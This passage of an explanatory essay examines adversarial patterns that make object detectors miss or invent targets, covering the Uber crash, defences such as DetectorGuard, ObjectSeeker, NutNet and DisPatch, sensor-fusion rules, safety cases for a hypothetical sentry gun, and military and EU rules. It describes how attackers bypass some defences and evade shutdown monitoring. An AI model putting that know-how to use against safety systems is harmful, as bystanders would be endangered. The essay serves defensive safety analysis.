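Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had immediately braked as hard as its software ever allowed, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. These rough calculations suggest that removing the delay would not have been enough, and that the designers would also have had to let the car brake more sharply.

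The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency among the contributing factors. But it also said that suppressing braking reduced safety, particularly in combination with not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable.

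Uber was relying on human review to make up for its protection against false alarms. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But it also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The same problem could affect the reviewer at a station, because a system that makes ten false alerts in three million scans gives its users good reason to trust the next alert.

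After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed harder braking and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In a simulation of the crash, a later version of the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

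## Do existing defences protect against false targets as well as against hiding?

Uber's delay made its car less likely to brake for nothing, but also slower to brake for a pedestrian. Defences against adversarial patterns involve a similar trade-off, and researchers have designed most of them to prevent misses. Some of these defences also reduce false targets, but others have no effect on false targets or increase their number.

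### A proof against hiding

An empirical defence has stopped the attacks that researchers tried on it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from detectors.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside an "objectness" model, which only estimates where there is an object of any kind. In an ordinary network, each internal value can depend on most of the image, so a small patch can change nearly all of them. In the objectness model, each value depends on a small square of pixels. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each square is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring squares start $s$ pixels apart, the number of values the patch can affect in each row or column is at most

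$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

In the main tests, $p$ was 32, $r$ was 33 and $s$ was 8, so a patch could affect at most 8 by 8 values out of 48 by 48.

Each value gives a positive or negative score to every kind of object. The program raises negative scores to zero and adds up the scores in each neighbourhood. An attacker trying to hide a person would want the corrupted values to give "person" strongly negative scores, but those scores count as zero. If the other values alone still give a high total, the patch can't hide the person from the objectness model.

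DetectorGuard then compares the two outputs and raises an alert if the objectness model finds something that the ordinary detector hasn't boxed. In a car, the alert might hand control back to the driver. If there is no alert, DetectorGuard passes on the ordinary detector's boxes unchanged.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal try every allowed position of the patch, set every vote the patch could affect to zero, and check whether enough votes remain. They prove that if an object passes, DetectorGuard will detect part of it or raise an alert, whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

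In PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and Mittal certified only 28.6% of objects against a patch far from the object, 20.7% against one nearby and 8.3% against one on the object itself. The patch covered only about 0.6% of the image. These figures assume an ordinary detector that makes no mistakes without an attack. With YOLOv4, they were 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5%.

The test is strict, because an object fails if the patch might work in even one position, and many objects in these photographs are hardly bigger than the patch. But most patterns for hiding people go on the person, where the guarantee is weakest. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard also raised a false alert on 4.0% of ordinary PASCAL VOC images. At that rate, a 30-frame-per-second camera would produce more than one false alert a second.

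### Covering half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certified many more objects with a simpler method. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, blacks out each side of each line in turn to make 120 extra images, and runs an ordinary detector on each one. If the whole patch is on one side of a line, one of these images has no patch in it, and the detector can find any object that is still visible there. ObjectSeeker adds the boxes from the extra images to those from the original image and removes duplicates.

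On PASCAL VOC, with a patch covering 1% of the image, the researchers compared the two defences using the same ordinary detector:

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 31.2% | 68.0% |
| Close to the object | 23.0% | 55.2% |
| On the object | 10.4% | 22.5% |

ObjectSeeker's figures also require the label to be correct, which DetectorGuard doesn't guarantee. But ObjectSeeker runs the detector 120 extra times, which takes a lot of compute, and its main proof covers only one patch. In a small test with two smaller patches on the object, a version with more masks certified only 5.1% of objects. When Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, put a patch on every person in a set of photographs, average precision was 49.7% with ObjectSeeker and 68.6% with no defence.

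Defences with a certified guarantee don't always perform better in practice either. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared defences under the same conditions. Against a single patch, YOLOv3 detected people with an average precision of about 69% with either certified defence and 87% with the best empirical one.

### When the label decides who is attacked

Xiang and Mittal give two reasons for prioritising defence against hiding. A car can still stop for an object it mislabels. A system also has to find an object before it can label it, so protecting the label is pointless if an attacker can hide the object.

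But securing detection alone would not have saved the villagers with turtle figurines in Kwik's story. If DetectorGuard had protected the sentry guns, the ordinary detector would still have reported a rifle in a villager's hand, and the objectness model, which discards labels by design, would have found an object in the same place. Because the two outputs matched, DetectorGuard would have raised no alert and the gun would have fired. Its guarantee would still have held, since no object was hidden.

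ObjectSeeker's guarantee about labels wouldn't necessarily prevent false targets, because it ensures that the output includes a box with the correct label but doesn't rule out boxes with wrong labels. Its program treats boxes with different labels as if they didn't overlap, and it always keeps the original detector's boxes. If a patch makes that detector label a civilian "soldier", the output can contain both a "civilian" box and a "soldier" box for the same person, and a gun that fires at any "soldier" box would still fire.

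Defences against hiding do protect people whom a system has to notice in order to spare, such as pedestrians.

DetectorGuard is also vulnerable to false objects. If only the ordinary detector reports an object, DetectorGuard accepts it, because the less accurate objectness model may have missed something real. An attacker might fool the objectness model too. DetectorGuard stops votes from falling below zero but sets no upper limit, because the proof that it protects against hiding doesn't need one. A patch on a blank wall could therefore add as many votes as its maker can produce. It could make both models report the same false object, or fool only the objectness model and cause an alert.

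### The proposed extension to false positives

Xiang and Mittal suggest a way to extend DetectorGuard to false positives. A separate classifier, built to resist patches, would label the contents of each box. If the label was "background", the program would delete the box. Otherwise, it would replace the detector's label with the classifier's.

This should work if the patch fills only a small part of the false box, because most of what the classifier receives is background. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may label it as some other object, and the system will report an object that isn't there. Xiang and Mittal call this acceptable because a patch has no correct label. That is reasonable if the aim is only to locate the patch, but not if the patch is a banner on a block of flats and the wrong label is "tank". Xiang and Mittal describe the extension as a strong empirical defence,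 without a proof.

The extension could also help an attacker hide, because fooling the second model into labelling a real person as background would delete that person's box.

No published defence appears to certify a detector against false objects, though such a guarantee seems possible in principle. A system could report an object only if the detector finds it in every one of several partly covered copies of an image, including one where the whole patch is covered. A false object that depends on the patch won't appear in that copy, so the system will drop it. But the system will also miss any real object small enough for a cover to hide, and an attacker could hide a larger one by fooling the detector on a single covered copy.

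### Guarantees for labels

There has been more progress with classifiers. *CrossCert* (2024) sets out what a certified warning has to do. Let $g$ be the classifier's label for an image and $v$ a check that is true when it raises a warning. An ordinary image $x$ has a certificate if, for every version $x'$ that an attacker could make with an allowed patch,

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; v(x') = \text{true}$$

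The guarantee is that any patch that changes the label sets off a warning, whether it turns "umbrella" into "rifle" or "rifle" into "umbrella". This suits a sentry gun better than DetectorGuard's guarantee does, provided the gun holds fire whenever there is a warning.

Earlier methods couldn't certify images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, or images that received different labels when different parts were covered. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) presents HiCert, which handles both, and reports certifying significantly more images than earlier methods.

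The certificate applies to the unpatched image, but a camera in use may record only the patched one. Its operator therefore can't simply look up whether the guarantee covers the person in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) works on certifying already patched images after deployment.

These guarantees also don't cover changes larger than the allowed patch, such as a patterned coat or a silicone mask. They don't help when the object really looks like a target, as a wooden rocket launcher does, because there is no patch to remove.

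### Finding and removing the pattern

A program that finds adversarial patterns could help against both false targets and hiding, since it can flag a patch whatever the patch's effect on the detector. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a model to find ten published patches pasted onto satellite images. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But the test used the same ten patches as the training, so the result shows only that known patterns are easy to spot.

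Unfamiliar patterns are harder to defend against. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, researchers tested SAC, a defence that finds patches and blanks them out, against one kind of adversarial clothing. Detectors protected by SAC found people with an average precision of only 4.17%. Retraining SAC on a larger collection of patches, which still didn't include that clothing, raised the figure to 71.29%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also identifies unfamiliar patches as a weakness of existing defences.

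Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, avoid training on patches at all. Their defence, NutNet, divides an image into blocks, then compresses and rebuilds each one with a small network trained only on ordinary images. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well and adversarial patterns badly, and NutNet covers the blocks that come out badly. Lin and colleagues say that most earlier defences worked only against hiding, so they tested both directions. NutNet raised the average precision on hidden objects from 49.3% to 72.6%, and cut it on created objects from 80.1% to 2.0%. (For created objects a lower figure is better, because the "object" is the patch.)

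Ma and colleagues also tested their defence, DisPatch, against both hiding and false targets. DisPatch uses an image-generating model to redraw the whole picture, then keeps the redrawn version wherever it differs most from the original. They compared it with NutNet, SAC, Jedi and PAD. For false targets, they used 873 photographs of printed patches from a public collection and counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object that overlapped the patch even slightly.

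| Defence | Average precision on hidden people | Patch reported as any object | Patch reported as the attacker's chosen object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 42.4% | 8.2% |
| SAC | 70.1% | 41.1% | 3.0% |
| Jedi | 83.4% | 33.7% | 3.3% |
| NutNet | 81.2% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| PAD | 87.2% | 33.8% | 1.7% |
| DisPatch | 89.3% | 24.8% | 1.3% |

Without any attack, the average precision on people was 93.9%, so DisPatch recovered about four fifths of the precision lost to hiding. It stopped only about two fifths of the attacks that created a false object of any kind. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that defences still do better against hiding.

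The last column is only limited evidence that defences stop attacks using a chosen label such as "person", because those attacks were weak even without a defence and worked far less often than the false stop signs in *Seeing isn't Believing*. NutNet's result against stronger created objects is better evidence that such a defence can work, but a low average precision doesn't mean that few attacks succeed. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, NutNet cut the average precision on untargeted created objects to 5.0%, yet a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

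Removing a patch can create a false target. PAD replaces patches with black pixels, and Ma and colleagues found that two detectors still reported the black areas as objects. The detector SSD reported an object in 31.5% of the photographs when no defence was used and in 43.7% when SAC was used. In physical tests, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that PAD can also cause misses, because it sometimes mistakes people for patches and removes them.

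Attackers can also design patterns to get past a particular defence. The same comparison found that SAC was easy to bypass this way. PAD was harder to bypass, partly because its large, complicated model makes gradients hard to use, but it took about half a minute per image. DisPatch takes about a third of a second, which suits reviewing recorded video better than use in a moving car.

*AntiStyler* is a faster recent defence that removes pixels with the "random" look of adversarial patterns. Defences of this kind would probably not remove a plain printed photograph, like the pictures of vehicles that fooled some 3D detectors, because it looks like the ordinary images the defences rely on.

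### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. While engineers train it, a program keeps attacking it and they teach it the right answer for the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct list of boxes and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. $f_\theta$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how wrong its output is. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise the error, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

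A detector's error normally rises for missed objects, wrong labels and invented boxes, so this method could in principle help against all of them. What the detector learns depends on where the attack puts its changes. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places patches inside the boxes of real objects and adds very faint noise to the whole image. Its detector had average precisions of 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of clothing that hide people from detectors. The first result was 29.7 points better than earlier defences.

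Those tests cover only hiding, and the training could conceivably make detectors more likely to report objects that aren't there. If strong patterns always appear on real objects during training, a detector might learn to treat a strong pattern as a sign of an object. Li and colleagues noticed that a detector could similarly use a patch in a fixed position to infer where the object's box should be. To reduce this risk, they place patches at random positions within the box. An obvious way to train against invented objects too would be to put some patches on empty walls and roads, with no object labelled there.

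Defences for classifiers tend to work against particular attacks, and no single one covers them all, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025). Many papers also leave out attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) covers attacks that make objects vanish, and *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) covers attacks that make a detector miss or mislabel a real object.

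### Checks across frames and surroundings

Xiang and Mittal left video for future work, although they expected that information from several frames would help. Whether it helps against hiding or against false targets depends on how the system uses the frames. A system that remembers objects, like the cars that remembered traffic signs, is harder to hide from but can keep a false object after it disappears. Requiring an object to persist before accepting it filters out brief false objects but makes hiding easier.

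A projected pedestrian might last an eighth of a second, like the image that fooled the Mobileye camera, so requiring a full second of continuous detection would reject it. But a car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres in a second, and an attacker could hide a real pedestrian by interrupting the detection once in that time. The rule also would not reject a poster, which stays in place.

A system can also check whether an object fits its surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes such a check and considers attacks that mislabel, hide or create objects. The check may catch a false stop sign in the middle of a field, but probably not a false soldier at a checkpoint, where soldiers are common.

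### Two sensors

Frames from one camera can all contain the same misleading pattern, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A second kind of sensor gives better evidence, but the deployer still has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camera and a thermal sensor each miss 10% of real targets and report a target in 1% of cases where there is none (the false-target rate). If their errors are independent, a system that requires both sensors to report a target misses $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of real targets and has a false-target rate of $0.01^2 = 0.01\%$. A system that accepts a report from either sensor misses $0.1^2 = 1\%$ of real targets and has a false-target rate of $1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$.

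An attacker who controls the camera's output can hide a target by making the camera report nothing, or create a false target by making it report one.

| Rule | Misses, no attack | False targets, no attack | Misses, attacker hiding | False targets, attacker creating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1% | 1.99% | 10% | 100% |
| Two out of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 1.99% |

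Requiring a detection from both sensors protects bystanders, because an attacker who fools the camera still needs the thermal sensor to make a mistake. But it also means that anyone who can fool the camera can hide from the system. Accepting a detection from either sensor protects against hiding, but lets an attacker who can fool the camera create a false target. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker resemble the "either" rule, since both accept every box from the ordinary detector and use a second source only to catch what that detector missed.

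With a third independent sensor, an attacker who controls one of the three can't single-handedly hide a target or create a false one. The other two sensors then have the same error rates as the two-sensor rules have without an attack.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which attackers can undermine. Two models that use the same camera image aren't independent, because one patch can affect both. Even a camera and a thermal sensor can make the same mistake, since a heated decoy with the right shape could fool both. A phone tracker and a camera are less likely to make the same mistake, unless the person carrying a swapped SIM card also looks like the target.

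A deployer can use different rules for different labels. A sentry gun could fire only if both its sensors detect a soldier, and hold fire if either detects a civilian. An attacker who controls one sensor could then easily stop the gun from firing, but could make it shoot a bystander only if the other sensor also made a mistake. However, enemy soldiers could protect themselves by fooling one sensor. An army might accept this weakness in a gun near a town, but not in a missile battery, where failing to fire can also kill people.

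## What must a safety case show about false targets?

An army that wants to put a two-sensor sentry gun near a town has to persuade somebody that the gun is safe enough there. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

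### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this gun will not shoot villagers". Nobody can test that directly, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or an inspection to support. The writer then argues that the broad claim follows if all the smaller ones are true. Engineers often draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the broad claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

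A defeater is a reason to doubt some step in the tree. It may contradict a claim, as when someone finds a bag that makes the gun fire at whoever carries it. It may also be a reason to doubt that accurate evidence supports the claim. For example, the gun may have made no errors in its trials, but nobody in them carried a patterned bag. This second kind of doubt is easy to overlook because every test report in the file is accurate.

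"The gun recognises soldiers accurately" is a poor claim for a safety case because it combines two claims, that the gun will find soldiers and that it won't mistake anyone else for one. Each needs its own evidence, since lowering the confidence threshold makes the gun find more soldiers but also misidentify more people as soldiers.

### Braking for ghosts

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the recognition software in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

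SMIRK's radar detects any object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules filter out implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes these checks.

The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues split this phrase in two. The "if" part means that SMIRK must not miss pedestrians. The "only if" part means that it must not brake for anything else, which they call ghost braking. They assessed the two hazards separately and set separate limits:

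| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Very high | High, and possibly fatal |
| Can the driver prevent the harm? | Yes, by braking | Almost never |
| Limit on errors | A miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres |
| Limit on repeated errors | In 99% of five-image sequences, at most one image with a miss | None |

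The 7% is a share of pedestrians and the 0.1% is a rate per image, so they are not directly comparable. Detectors have no natural count of correct rejections, because an image has no definite number of empty places.

The risk of a false positive can also be higher per encounter than per image. In SMIRK's published design, one accepted image appears to be enough to start braking. The system processes ten images a second, so an object that stays on a collision course for four seconds creates 40 chances of a false positive. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per image and errors are independent between images, the chance of at least one is about 4%.

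SMIRK also has much more evidence about pedestrians than about other objects. The researchers generated 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian and only 100 with something else. The other objects were plain spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which are unlike the dogs, bins and life-size cardboard policemen found on real roads. The final verification used only the cubes and pyramids. The researchers warn that such negative examples are of particularly limited value when they come from a simulator.

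Borg and colleagues did not consider attackers. They followed ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, which explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. Two of SMIRK's design choices would still affect attacks. The radar must detect an object first, so a figure projected onto an empty road should not trigger the brakes. The anomaly detector might reject a traffic cone with a strange pattern that makes it pass for a pedestrian, but it might also reject a real pedestrian in a strangely patterned coat, and then SMIRK wouldn't brake.

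### An argument for a system that proposes people

Suppose an army guards a base beside a town with software that watches a camera and a thermal sensor. When the software identifies an armed enemy, it proposes that person as a target, and an operator decides whether to fire. (The system is an invention, and so are its numbers.)

The hazard is that the army shoots someone it should have spared because an attacker altered that person, their surroundings or a signal about them. The safe default is to propose nobody as a target, and it must apply when the software is unsure, a sensor fails or the sensors disagree. Marking the person "unidentified" and still showing them to the operator is not enough, because an operator under pressure may treat the mark as a warning.

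The claim about induced false targets might be that, within the stated threat model, an attacker cannot cause more than one wrongful shooting before the system stops. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The claim depends on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the ways an enemy could make a bystander look armed | Published attacks, intelligence about the enemy, attempts by the army's own testers | A method that nobody listed, such as handing out realistic toy guns |
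| An attack makes the software propose a bystander in at most 5% of attempts | Trials with patterns that testers computed against this exact software | A better pattern, or a software update after the trials |
| The operator rejects at least 95% of false proposals | Trials that mix true and false proposals at a realistic pace | The operator sees only the image that fooled the software |
| The software proposes nobody when a sensor fails or the sensors disagree | Tests that block or contradict each sensor | Some component treats a missing signal as hostile |
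| After any shooting, the system stops until an officer has investigated | Inspection of the lock, and drills | A commander overrides the lock, or one pattern fools several guns at once |

The numbers in the second and third rows sound reassuring. Together they mean that an attempt on a bystander leads to a shooting 0.25% of the time, if the software's errors and the operator's are independent. But an attacker who hands out 500 bags makes 500 attempts, and the chance of at least one shooting is then

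$$1-(1-0.0025)^{500} \approx 71\%$$

The top claim can therefore hold only if the last row does, because an error rate per attempt is a poor measure of safety when the enemy decides how many attempts to make, whereas a rule that stops the gun works no matter how many bags there are.

The claims about errors also support each other less than the table suggests, because a toy gun or a realistic mask fools the operator as well as the software. The operator's 95% from ordinary trials does not measure performance in that case, so the safety case should give a separate figure for false targets that look convincing to people.

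### Where stopping is not safe

The rule "when unsure, propose nobody" works for the base because a human guard can still look out of the window. SMIRK likewise does nothing when unsure, because its designers assumed that the driver would brake. They rated the driver's ability to avoid a pedestrian the system missed as high. The fatal Uber crash, in which the operator was inattentive, gives reason to doubt that assumption.

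A driverless car, by contrast, should normally slow down while it gathers more evidence if its camera and lidar disagree about whether someone is in the road. Needless braking is much more dangerous on a motorway than in a town, so the car's safety case needs separate claims for different speeds.

Missile defence has no safe default, because holding fire can be as deadly as firing by mistake. A safety case therefore can't rely on the system holding fire when in doubt. It has to set limits on both mistaken firing and failure to fire, for the same threshold and the same conditions, and show that both limits hold under attack. If they can't both hold, the deployer has to change something else, for example by keeping civilian aircraft out of the area or adding a source of identification that the enemy can't jam.

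A shutdown rule is also more dangerous for a missile battery than for the sentry gun near the town, because an enemy who can make the battery shut down may win the battle. Making the sentry gun shut down would hide the enemy's soldiers from one sensor system.

### Three thousand trials without an error

The most familiar evidence in a safety case is a long run of tests with no failures. If a system makes an error with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers usually ask which values of $p$ would make a clean run less than 5% likely, and rule those out:

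$$p \;\leq\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. SMIRK's limit on false positives per image is also 0.1%. Confirming a rate as low as the Metropolitan Police's 0.0003% would take about a million trials without an error.

The calculation has two conditions, and either can easily fail even without an attacker. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames from a 100-second video don't count as 3,000 trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the army will use the system. Tests in a desert in June are weak evidence of how it will perform in a town in a snowstorm.

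An attacker breaks the condition about resemblance on purpose. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the system wrongly reports a target in situation $x$, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary testing estimates the average of $e$ over the situations $D$ that the testers expect. The attacker chooses a change $a$ from the set $A$ of changes they can make, and looks for the one that works best:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,e(x)\,]}_{\text{ordinary testing}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,e(a(x))\,]}_{\text{the attacker's best result}}$$

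A system's error rate can be tiny on unaltered objects and close to 1 on altered ones. For example, the classifier tested on the 3D-printed turtle would have correctly identified any number of photographs of unaltered prints, yet it misclassified the altered print almost every time.

A clean record can also mislead when only a few people carry the pattern. Suppose one person in 500 has an item that works 60% of the time, as in the station example. The attack alone then makes 0.12% of the people who pass false targets, which is above the 0.1% maximum that the clean run seemed to guarantee.

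Three million ordinary trials would lower the bound for ordinary villagers to one in a million, but the rate for villagers with patterned bags would still be unknown.

### Evidence that allows for an attacker

A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, searches directly for the best result an attacker could achieve. Its findings mean little without a written threat model, which should state whether the team knew the software's parameters, how large a pattern it could use, whether it could touch the sensors, how long it had, and what it was trying to do. If the army only asks its testers to get past the gun, they will look for ways to hide from it, as RAND's researchers did when they left false positives for later work.

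When a red team succeeds, the safety case should report the success rate of its strongest design, not the average over all its designs, because an enemy will use the strongest. A failed red team is harder to interpret. If 59 independently made designs all fail, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of such designs that work. That bound is useful only against an enemy that picks designs at random, and an enemy with a larger budget will keep working until it finds a design that succeeds.

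Certified bounds don't depend on the testers' skill, but none appears to cover the false objects that an attack makes a detector report. Even a certificate for a classifier's label covers only particular images. If 80% of the images in a test collection are certified, the claim that 80% of images of villagers would be too is statistical, and it assumes that they resemble the collection. An enemy might be able to choose villagers whose images wouldn't be certified.

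Limits on where, when and how often a system acts reduce the harm from an attack without making the attack less likely to fool the system. If a gun can fire only inside a fenced strip, the enemy has to get bystanders into the strip. If the army switches the gun on only during an assault, a pattern that a villager carries home from the market will usually have no effect. A limit on the number of shootings is the easiest to defend in a safety case, since it doesn't depend on what the enemy knows. But it has to apply to all the guns together. Twenty guns that may each fire once before someone investigates can kill 20 people in the same minute if one pattern fools them all. The enemy can also use decoys to use up the permitted shootings and then attack.

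If a safety case relies on a thermal sensor to confirm what the camera reports, it must show how often the thermal sensor also reports a target when an attacker has fooled the camera. That rate may be much higher than the sensor's ordinary error rate, so it isn't enough to show that the two sensors agreed. The confirming sensor must also check the fact that the attacker falsified. In Kwik's story, a thermal sensor that only detects people would have confirmed every villager with a turtle as a target, because the villagers were people. SMIRK's radar has the same limitation, since it confirms that there is an object in the road but not that the object is a pedestrian.

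Monitoring means checking for signs of an attack while the system is running. Counting the system's proposals can reveal a large attack quickly, but a small one may go on for weeks. Suppose the software near the town normally proposes two targets a day, at random times, and shuts down if it reaches seven in one day. (These numbers are also invented.) Without an attack, that happens on about 0.45% of days, or once every seven months. An enemy who hands out hundreds of bags would probably trigger the shutdown within hours. But if the enemy creates only one false target a day, the system would shut down on about 1.7% of days, so the attack would last 60 days on average.

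The army could catch the patient enemy sooner by investigating every proposal the operator rejects, since each one might be a failed attack. But this takes staff time, and an enemy with plenty of bags would try to use up that time.

The limit on shootings and the tests of the default are the strongest of these kinds of evidence, because they hold up even if the enemy has a pattern that nobody has thought of. Red-team results and confirmation make it less likely that the army will need the limit or the default. A case that relies only on detection accuracy would include no evidence about the town.

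### What the rules ask for

Most rules that ask for robustness against attacks don't say which error to prevent. Military rules on autonomous weapons come closest to doing so. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on such weapons. One of its stated purposes is to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

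The directive asks for several of the measures above. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Developers must make AI resilient to adversarial attacks, and the weapon must be monitored after it enters service. A weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its designers come to expect substantially different countermeasures.

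The directive sets no numerical limits. It says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding risk "by never engaging targets". That is a reasonable position for an army, but it leaves the officials who review the weapon to decide how many wrongly shot villagers are acceptable.

Some weapons don't need that review. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds and prioritises them. The system near the town would probably qualify, so it would need testing but not the approval of senior officials. The directive also exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. This exemption relies on the weapon identifying its targets correctly,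 which Patriot failed to do in the 2003 shootdowns.

The definition of an unintended engagement is unclear in one case. If a villager's patterned bag fools the system and an operator approves the shot, the operator intends to hit the person on the screen but not to hit a villager. The sensible reading is that this engagement is unintended, and a safety case should count it that way. Otherwise, human approval could turn every induced false target into an intended one.

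Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires providers to state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used. The European Commission's online guide, *Article 15*, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against. But the Act's article doesn't distinguish a miss from a false target. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the technical problem as "unintended changes in model outputs", which covers both. A provider could therefore test thoroughly against attacks that hide people, report a good average and say nothing about impersonation.

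Article 14 of the Act does guard against false matches. Nobody may act on a match from a remote face recognition system unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though national law can exempt the police and border authorities. The rule doesn't guard against missed matches, since nobody checks the people the system failed to match.

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the sentry gun. The Act also leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation. Its robustness rules mainly affect the police watch list, among the systems in the earlier comparison of errors.

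Car makers follow several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each covering part of the problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but misjudge the road. Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity, though it isn't obvious that a poster lying on a road is a cybersecurity problem when nobody has broken into anything. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and asks for an assurance argument about the AI component.

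None of these road standards specifies whether a miss or a false alarm is worse. Developers have to work out the hazards for their own system, as the SMIRK team did when it separated missed pedestrians from ghost braking. This is better than a single accuracy requirement, but different teams may analyse ghost braking and attacks. A car maker's safety case could then carefully address accidental ghost braking and hacking but omit people who cause ghost braking on purpose.

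| Rule | Does it cover attacks on recognition? | Does it say which error to prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Yes, force against unintended people or objects |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14, on face recognition | Not specifically | In effect, false matches |
| ISO 21448 | No | No, developers identify the hazards |

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September and no new text appears to be public, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, told Breaking Defense that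 he saw more continuity than change in the president's order.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the hazard in the sample argument, asking how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego, 2026). He explained that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could therefore gain more from inducing one shooting than from hiding a vehicle, and a red team's threat model should include that motive. Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which may fall outside the directive if the software isn't part of a weapon.

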